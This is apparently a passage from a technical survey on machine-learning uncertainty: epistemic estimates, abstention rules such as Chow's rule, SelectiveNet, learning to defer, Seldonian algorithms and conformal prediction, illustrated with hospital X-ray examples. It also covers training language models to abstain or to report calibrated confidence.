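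Disagreement between ensemble members can also be too large. For a linear model with more weights than training examples, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the variance of the random starting weights, so doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty even though the data are the same. A deep ensemble trained once on one dataset is closer to this second case, and real ensembles probably fall between the two. An ensemble sampled from the true Bayesian posterior would have given the right answer in the first experiment, so the error comes from how ordinary ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. All of Young's experiments use synthetic data.

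### A different measure for each loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, think that part of the dispute is unnecessary. In their view, researchers need not argue over which measure of epistemic uncertainty is correct, because each one follows from a choice of loss. They start from the subjective risk, which is the expected loss of the true probabilities $p$ if outcomes followed the model's forecasts. With log-loss, its average over the ensemble is

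$$D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p) \;+\; \text{epistemic part} \;+\; \text{aleatoric part},$$

where the last two terms are the same as in the entropy decomposition. The first term, the bias, measures how far the averaged forecast is from the truth. Suppose both members of an ensemble give a patient a 10% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 90%. The epistemic part is 0, the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the bias is 2.54 bits. A hospital can calculate the first two from the forecasts, but it would need to know the true probabilities to calculate the bias.

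With squared loss, the epistemic part is the variance of the forecasts, which can rank patients differently from mutual information. If two members give one patient a 50% and a 70% chance of pneumonia, the mutual information is 0.030 bits and the variance is 0.0100. If they give another patient 1% and 13%, the mutual information is higher, at 0.047 bits, but the variance is lower, at 0.0036. Alamri and colleagues explain why such measures disagree, but their decomposition does not determine which loss a hospital should use.

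### Tests against true regret

Researchers usually test epistemic estimates on a substitute task, such as detecting unfamiliar images, because most datasets have one label per input and so do not reveal the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people labelled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. If 45 of 50 people chose "cat", the true probability of "cat" counts as 90%. The regret of a forecast under log-loss is then the KL divergence from these probabilities to the forecast.

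They ranked the images by each method's uncertainty estimate and measured how well the ranking picked out the images with high regret. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a random order. The table gives the scores of four of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential learning | 0.153 | 0.152 |
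| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10% of units) | 0.540 | 0.501 |
| Posterior network | 0.576 | 0.554 |

(Monte Carlo dropout repeats a forecast with random parts of the network switched off.) Evidential learning had the best score, which is surprising given the theory of Bengs and colleagues and the method's poor results on ImageNet. But its epistemic and aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of 0.999, so it identified the difficult images without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Posterior networks, which use a similar objective, came second to last.

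On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate identified regret better than the epistemic one for thirteen of the fourteen methods. This probably reflects the data as well as the methods. The networks made most of their avoidable errors on images that people also found ambiguous, so the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87. This makes CIFAR-10H a poor test of how well a method separates the two. On two other datasets, where total risk and regret differed more, combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-offs than using the better estimate alone.

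The substitute tasks predicted regret poorly. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by regret correlated at 0.18 with their ranking by detection of moderately unfamiliar images and at 0.04 for very unfamiliar ones. Two seeds of the regret test correlated at 0.93, so chance does not explain the mismatch. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on a set of photographs labelled by apparent age. These results count against treating the detection of unfamiliar images as general evidence of good epistemic estimates, and much of the case for epistemic AI rests on such detection.

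The test is limited because fifty people can share a mistake, and the researchers used only one network architecture per dataset. It also measures regret on images similar to the training data, so a method could do well and still be overconfident on images from a new scanner.

### What a better estimate changes

Epistemic uncertainty is less useful than it might seem for deciding which images a hospital should have labelled next. On two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. Choosing the examples with the highest total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing those with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues found that even choosing examples by their true regret generally worked less well than using standard scores such as the entropy of the forecast. An unusual image can have a high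 regret, but its label may teach the network little about other patients.

Young's distinction matters more when the hospital is choosing which data to collect. If the uncertainty comes from having too few images from the old scanner, the hospital should collect more of them. If it comes from the new scanner, a small labelled sample from that machine is more useful than any number of old images. The hospital cannot tell from a single epistemic score which scanner's images it needs.

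For an individual patient, a better estimate shows whether more knowledge could change the decision. Paplhám and colleagues describe two photographs. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first, and the model's forecast is also 50%. Everyone calls the second a cat, but the model gives "cat" only 55%. The first has the higher expected log-loss, 0.69 nats against 0.60, but none of it is regret, while all of the second's is. If the photographs were X-rays, a better reader could help only with the second, and the first patient would need a different kind of test. (A model can also abstain on the basis of such an estimate.)

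The value of resolving a disagreement between ensemble members also depends on the costs of the decision. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20, the hospital should flag any patient whose probability of pneumonia is above 4.8%. It flags the patient with forecasts of 50% and 70% whichever member is right, so resolving that disagreement is worth nothing. It also flags the patient with forecasts of 1% and 13%, because the average is 7%. But if that patient's true probability is 1%, flagging has an expected cost of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for clearing the patient. Finding out which member is right would save 0.79 in that case and nothing if the true probability is 13%, or about 0.40 on average if each member is equally likely to be right. A second test that settles the question is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 40% of the cost of a false alarm. This calculation assumes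 that one of the members is right. If they all make the same mistake, the hospital will not know that it needs the test.

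## Letting the model abstain

A model that can abstain lets a hospital send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. The hospital then has to decide how much doubt justifies the radiologist's time.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in the 1950s while studying character recognition. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and an abstention cost $c$. If the most likely diagnosis has probability $p_{\max}$, giving it has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. The model should therefore answer when

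$$1 - p_{\max} \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\max} \ge 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.2$, the model should answer only if the top diagnosis has a probability of at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter. The model should answer for a patient at 88% and for one at 96%, so it only has to place patients on the right side of the threshold. With two diagnoses, the top one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model with $c$ above 0.5 never abstains.

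With the earlier losses of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and a loss of 0.5 for a referral, referring has the lowest expected loss for any patient whose probability of pneumonia is between 2.5% and 50%. This range replaces the single threshold of 4.8%.

### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, describe a model that can abstain as a predictor $h$ with a selection function $g$, where $g(x) = 1$ means that the model answers and $g(x) = 0$ that it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

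$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays. It gives its top diagnosis a probability of 99% for 600 of them, 90% for 250, 75% for 100 and 60% for 50. If these probabilities are accurate, the thresholds below give these results.

| Answer if top probability is at least | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost at $c = 0.2$ |
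|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | 76 |
| 70% | 95% | 56 | 5.9% | 66 |
| 80% | 85% | 31 | 3.6% | 61 |
| 95% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 86 |

The total cost is lowest at the 80% threshold, as Chow's rule predicts. The strictest threshold has the lowest selective risk, but it sends 400 X-rays to the radiologist. Selective risk therefore means little without the corresponding coverage.

### Training the predictor and the selection together

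Most systems train an ordinary classifier first and add a threshold afterwards. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to a student who revises ten topics for an exam on which she may choose five questions. She might do better by studying the five easiest topics thoroughly. Their network, SelectiveNet, has one output for the prediction and another for the decision to answer, and it trains both by minimising

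$$\widehat{\text{selective risk}} + \lambda\,\max\{0,\ \kappa - \widehat{\text{coverage}}\}^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the coverage the designer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short of it. A third output learns to predict the label of every training image, because the network would otherwise fit a convenient subset of them before it had learned useful features. The designers discard this output after training.

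The table gives error rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary network abstains when its highest class probability is too low.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Ordinary network with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 |

At 90% coverage of the 10,000 test images, the simple threshold reduces errors from 679 to about 260, and SelectiveNet reduces them to about 219. The simple threshold provides most of this reduction. SelectiveNet makes fewer errors, but it needs a separately trained network for each level of coverage.

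When Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on the training images to set coverage, both methods missed their target. With a target of 75%, the ordinary network answered 64% of test images and SelectiveNet 80%. Resetting the threshold on new images, which need no labels, corrects this. With 5,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target at 95% confidence, provided that future images come from the same distribution.

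### Deferring to a person who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule charges the same cost for every abstention, although a radiologist may find some X-rays much harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in 2018 with an approach called learning to defer, which counts the person's errors as well. If $m$ is the radiologist's answer and $c$ is now only the cost of her time, the objective is

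$$\min_{h,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,\ell(h(x),y) + (1-g(x))\,(\ell(m,y) + c)\,\big].$$

The model should answer when its probability of error is at most the radiologist's plus $c$, the penalty for a referral. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misdiagnosing one patient and a 10% chance of misdiagnosing another, while the radiologist's chances are 30% and 2%. A threshold on the model's confidence would refer the first patient before the second. With $c = 0.05$, referring only the first gives a total expected loss of 0.45, while referring only the second gives 0.27.

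To train a model to decide which X-rays to refer to a radiologist, the designers need X-rays with both the radiologist's reading and an independent diagnosis, such as one from a laboratory test. If they use her readings as the correct labels, she will appear to make no mistakes. The learned rule also depends on who reads the referred cases, so it may be wrong for a new colleague or for the same radiologist at the end of a night shift.

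### Confident answers about unfamiliar inputs

All these rules rely on the model's confidence being meaningful for the input. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray's average brightness $b$, with log-odds of $10(b - 0.5)$. In the training data, brightness runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so the brightest image gets a probability of 95%. A new scanner produces an image of healthy lungs with a brightness of 1.0. The model gives this patient a 99.3% probability of pneumonia, higher than for any training image, so under Chow's rule it answers.

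Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine an input with a rare combination of features, even if the input is far from the decision boundary.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection applies where the label is unclear, and novelty rejection where there was little or no training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity, which is mostly aleatoric. A system needs a separate test for novelty, such as the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the training set, or an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

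A simple version measures these distances for held-out images from the old scanner and sets the limit so that 99% of those images pass. The system answers only if an image passes both this test and Chow's rule. In a hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, the novelty test would reject about 1,000 ordinary images. If it also caught all roughly 100 images with the rare implant, only one rejection in eleven would involve an implant.

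The choice of distance matters too, because a network may place an image from the new scanner close to familiar ones, as Löhr and colleagues acknowledged for their credal sets. An unfamiliar image also isn't necessarily a difficult one, so a harmless mark in the corner could make the system abstain on every image from a new scanner.

### Right answers or "I don't know"

Learning theorists have asked whether a model can abstain reliably without any assumption about which inputs will come next. In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework of Lihong Li and colleagues, inputs arrive one at a time in any order. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct label. The probability that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be small, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must stay within a limit.

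If one rule in a finite class is always right, a learner can avoid all mistakes by keeping every rule that agrees with the labels so far and answering only when they all give the same prediction. Each time the learner abstains, the true label eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 rules, it may have to abstain 999 times.

Allowing one mistake reduces this number considerably. If the learner predicts the majority label whenever at most 32 rules predict otherwise, and abstains in all other cases, each abstention removes at least 33 rules, so at most 30 can occur before a mistake. A mistake leaves at most 32 rules, after which the cautious method needs at most 31 more abstentions, for a total of at most 61. Sayedi and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2010.

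Infinite classes can be much harder to learn. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval of numbers and 0 outside it. If the learner has seen only zeros, any new number could lie in a tiny interval that contains none of the earlier ones, so the learner can never safely answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that even this basic class is impossible to learn in such a demanding setting.

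### Abstaining under an arbitrary change of inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues make the problem manageable by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs. The learner has $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from any other distribution $Q$. The same rule $f$ must determine the correct labels under both distributions, and $f$ must belong to a class with VC dimension $d$.

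Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses ERM throughout:

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. To find one, it runs ERM on an artificial dataset that contains many copies of each training example with $h$'s label and one copy of each test input with the opposite label.
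3. It rejects every input on which the two classifiers disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test batch.

The search includes the true rule $f$, which agrees with $h$ on all the training examples. When the search stops, the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong therefore make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, because otherwise the search could have picked $f$ and continued. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few future inputs from $P$.

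With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of inputs from $Q$ that the model answers wrongly is at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and the share of inputs from $P$ that it rejects is at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For linear rules on ten features and $\delta = 0.05$, 10,000 examples give an error limit of 60%, which is too high to be useful. With a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples, the limits are 7.2% for errors and 3.6% for rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on a rate proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas ordinary learning with correct labels achieves roughly $d/n$.

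The rejection rate under $Q$ has no fixed limit, since the safest response to entirely new images may be to reject them all. If every input is at most $\Lambda$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the rejection rate under $Q$ is at most $\Lambda$ times the rate under $P$. In the example of two hospitals with different age mixes, $\Lambda$ is 3, so the million-example model would reject at most 10.7% of patients at the new hospital.

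The batch is essential because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, but the cluster is visible in the batch. A group of unusual lung scans from a new disease could show up the same way, though perhaps only after the hospital had diagnosed the first patients.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A version of the method that does not use the labels when choosing what to reject was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

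The guarantee doesn't cover changes in the correct label for a given input, such as the expiring contracts in the IBM project. It also weakens quickly when no rule is perfect. If the best rule errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs under both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\eta}$. For $\eta = 1\%$, the square root is 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using abstention to compensate for unrepresentative data. A face classifier trained on light-skinned people might reject mainly dark-skinned ones, and more diverse training data would be the better remedy.

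### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but developers often score it in a way that discourages this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On such tests, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

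They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which does not fit its own formula.) This is Chow's rule with $c = 1-t$.

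*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests the proposal on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce false answers, each model wrote two responses and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower with this method than without it. But the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions. Coverage fell from 93% to 56%, and selective risk from 47% to 25%.

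When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the cautious version scored higher for all four models, whether or not there was a penalty. But stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough on their own. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Training language models to abstain

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model tries several answers to each question and training makes those that score better than the others more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. If a model abstains once and is wrong once on the same question, a right-or-wrong reward gives both responses the same score, while the three-way reward gives the abstention a higher one.

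The experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both trained with each kind of reward. The table gives average percentages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Coverage and selective risk follow from the shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Right or wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
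| Llama | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama with documents | Right or wrong | 52.2 | 47.7 | 99.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama with documents | Three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen | Right or wrong | 28.6 | 70.6 | 99.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 31.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen with documents | Right or wrong | 47.9 | 50.1 | 98.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen with documents | Three-way | 37.6 | 14.6 | 52.2 | 28.0 |

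The three-way reward removed far more wrong answers than correct ones. But a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer encourages answering whenever confidence exceeds 50%, a threshold too low for medical use. At a penalty of 3, all four models would score below zero.

An older method labels a training question "I don't know" if the model repeatedly gets it wrong, and trains the model to reproduce the labels. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Qwen trained this way answered 21% of questions without documents, while Llama answered 89% with them, so it is hard to predict how often a model will abstain after this training.

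*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) allows any penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that each penalty trains a model for only one threshold. It instead trains a single model to follow whatever target the user states, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

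Other models follow stated thresholds poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the instructions set a threshold of only 10%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Qwen model gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight as the stated threshold. Some models trained with an option to abstain end up always abstaining. *KARL* (2026) points out that learning stops once all the sampled responses to a question get the same reward, which would make constant abstention hard to reverse.

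An alternative is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence $q$, and let ordinary software apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2,$$

where the indicator is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. The model therefore gains by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. Log-loss would not work here. At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward would be $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

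Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions about short passages, some of which lacked the facts needed for an answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
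| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

These models answered every question, so their coverage was 100%. The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions while barely reducing accuracy. On other datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, which makes a 75% confidence threshold unreliable. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful abstention, because a model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence for every question. Here, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 69% of pairs, so a threshold would still reject many correct answers.

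It is too early to say which kind of training is best. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that TruthRL used its own data, settings and automated grader, so its gains don't carry over directly to other experiments. The paper recommends comparing such training with prompting and answer selection, which take less compute, under the same scoring rule.

### Who handles the abstained cases

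An abstention helps only if someone or something else can deal with the case. If the model in the earlier table reads 1,000 X-rays a day with a coverage of 85%, it refers 150 of them, which take 12.5 hours of a radiologist's time at five minutes each. When a new scanner arrives, a good novelty test may refer every image, just when the hospital has the least experience with them. A radiologist who is rushed may then make more errors than the designers assumed.

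The cases a model refers to a radiologist are harder than average, and some will be ambiguous even to the radiologist. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice and gets "I don't know" may have no specialist to turn to. Designers could at least have the chatbot explain what information is missing or where to get help.

Varshney and Alemzadeh note that human review suits only decisions that can wait. When a system must act within milliseconds, they see no option except a mechanism like the dead man's handle, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. This works for a train because a stationary train is usually safe. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident, and a surgical robot cannot always pause halfway through a cut.

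Abstaining carries its own risk in these settings, and $c$ in Chow's rule has to include it. If carrying on gives a self-driving car a 1% chance of crashing and an emergency stop gives it a 3% chance of an equally bad crash, it should carry on, however unfamiliar the scene. Pulling over to the hard shoulder might lower the risk to 0.2%, but only if the car can still steer there safely. Designers therefore have to build the fallback and test it, including in the unfamiliar conditions that would trigger it, before they can rely on abstention.

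## Constraining the probability of harm with statistical tests

Designers can also use a statistical test to decide whether to deploy a model. They still aim for good average performance, but they accept a model only if the test indicates that its rate of harm is below a limit.

### A limit on harm

A chance-constrained objective minimises the ordinary risk among models that harm at most a share $\varepsilon$ of patients:

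$$\min_{h\in H}\ R_P(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h \text{ harms } (x,y)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose model A has a risk of 4% and harms 1.5% of patients, while model B has a risk of 5% and harms 0.8%. If the limit on harm is $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the hospital must choose B. Under a weighted loss, enough extra correct answers from A could outweigh its additional harm. The constraint prevents this, but it doesn't favour reducing harm further once a model is below the limit.

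The hospital cannot check this constraint directly, because it does not know $P$. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore constrain the learning algorithm instead of the model. An algorithm $a$ turns a dataset $D$ into a model $a(D)$, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

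$$\Pr_D\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If $g$ is the probability of harm minus $\varepsilon$, the hospital sets two limits. The share of patients harmed should be at most $\varepsilon$, and the chance that an unlucky dataset leads the hospital to accept a model that exceeds this limit is at most $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that enforce limits like these Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

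### A Seldonian algorithm step by step

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Using only $D_1$, it selects one candidate model that should perform well and also pass the coming test.
3. It uses $D_2$ to calculate an upper confidence limit on $g$ for the candidate.
4. If the limit is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

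The candidate is fixed before the algorithm looks at $D_2$, so the simple inequality for a single model applies, however large the hypothesis class.

For example, a hospital might use 6,000 X-rays to select a candidate and 4,000 to test it, with $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality adds $\sqrt{\ln 20/8000}$, or 1.9 percentage points, to the observed rate of harm. A candidate that harms 120 of the 4,000 patients has an upper limit of 4.9% and passes, while one that harms 150 has an observed rate of 3.75% but an upper limit of 5.7%, so it fails. The algorithm therefore has to select a candidate in step 2 with an estimated rate of harm well below 5%, since one close to 5% would nearly always fail the test.

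A t-test gives the second candidate an upper limit of about 4.2%, so it would pass. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is usually reasonable but not exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recommends them as a compromise, because strict versions tend to need too much data to be practical. With Hoeffding's inequality, the second candidate would need about 9,600 test images to pass at the same observed rate.

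The guarantee limits the chance of returning an unsafe model, not the chance that a returned model is unsafe. If every candidate is slightly over the safety limit, up to 5% of datasets will still produce a pass, and every model that passes will be unsafe. An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" also satisfies the constraint, so designers need to know how often an algorithm returns a useful model.

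The guarantee also covers only one test. If a team adjusts its model after each failure and retests it on the same $D_2$, the chance of accepting an unsafe model could be as high as 50% over ten attempts. The team needs new test data each time, or a stricter test that accounts for all ten attempts.

### Experiments on grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first predicted the grade point averages of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, on average. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other with about 95% probability. The grades are on a 4.0 scale, according to UMass, where several of the researchers worked.

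The next task was to predict whether a student's GPA would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 trials. The Seldonian classifiers reliably met all five definitions without losing much accuracy. Two existing fair classification methods each violated at least one.

In the third experiment, an algorithm adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial treatment. A standard algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

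Keeping the initial treatment was counted as safe, so some of those successes involved no change in treatment. The constraint also only compares the new treatment with the initial one, so if the initial treatment is dangerous, it would allow a new one that is equally dangerous. Thomas and colleagues present all three experiments as proofs of principle, and say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

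*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split, safety test and "no solution found" option to training on human feedback. It uses a t-test, so its guarantee is also approximate.

### Testing for rare harms

The data requirements become severe when the acceptable rate of harm is very low. The earlier formula for the highest plausible crash probability after a run of safe drives, with its level set to 0.05, also gives the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm $p$ after $n$ independent trials without harm:

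$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1%, and after the 200 diabetes trials, it is about 1.5%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a designer needs about three million trials without harm. A hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year would take about 30 years to read that many.

A system whose true rate of harm is exactly one in a million meets the requirement, but it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without harm and passing the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about one in 28 million. Even the 130 million miles driven on autopilot before the first known death give an upper limit on the death rate of about one per 43 million miles.

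Designers can save trials by testing a known hazard separately. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the rare implant. If a model makes no harmful error on 300 X-rays with implants, its error rate on such patients is below about 1%, so implants add at most about one harmful error per 100,000 patients. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for implants to turn up in a random sample, but it only works for hazards that somebody has thought of. Random trials also include unimagined hazards, in proportion to how often they occur. But showing that a catastrophe will almost never happen may take more random trials than is feasible, and designers then need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system could fail.

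### Conformal prediction

A test can set how cautious a model is, as well as accept or reject the model. Conformal prediction does this by returning a set of possible labels instead of one. Once the model is trained, the designers calibrate only the threshold for including a label.

To apply it, the hospital collects 999 labelled X-rays that the model was not trained on. It gives each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, and finds the 950th smallest score. If this is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 60% to pneumonia, 30% to healthy and 10% to tuberculosis, the set is {pneumonia, healthy}.

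This works if the new patient is exchangeable with the 999 others, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95%. In general, for a chosen error level $\alpha$, the set $C(X)$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The model can be poor and the guarantee will still hold, but its sets will be larger.

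This probability is an average over both patients and calibration samples. The true share of sets that contain the correct diagnosis typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration patients, and by about 2.2 points with 99. The average over patients can hide larger differences between groups. If 80% of patients are under 65 and their sets are right 98% of the time, the overall figure would still be 95% if older patients' sets were right only 83% of the time.

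### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Conformal risk control extends the method to other losses. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration patient $i$, between 0 and 1. The hospital picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on that patient is then at most $\alpha$, again on average over calibration samples. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct label.

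Suppose the hospital wants to miss at most 2% of pneumonias and has 999 calibration patients with the disease. It lowers its threshold for flagging patients until it misses at most 19 of the 999. For a limit of one in a million, it would need at least 999,999 such patients and no misses. That is a third of the three million needed for 95% confidence, because a guarantee that holds only on average is weaker.

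The theorem requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A loss that includes only missed pneumonias meets this condition, but one that also includes false alarms does not, because more caution means more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without the condition, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum whatever limit the designer chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example hardly changes the result.

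*Learn then Test* (2021) needs no such condition and gives a high-probability guarantee. For each candidate setting, the designer tests the hypothesis that its risk is above $\alpha$. The method keeps the settings for which the test rejects this hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, every setting it keeps has risk at most $\alpha$, so the designer can choose the most useful one. If no setting passes, the method returns no solution, as a Seldonian algorithm can.

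The type of guarantee makes a considerable difference to what the hospital may accept:

| Guarantee that the miss rate is at most 2% | Misses allowed among 999 calibration patients |
|---|---|
| On average over calibration samples | 19 |
| With 95% confidence, for one threshold fixed in advance | 12 |
| With 95% confidence, for a choice among 20 thresholds | 8 |

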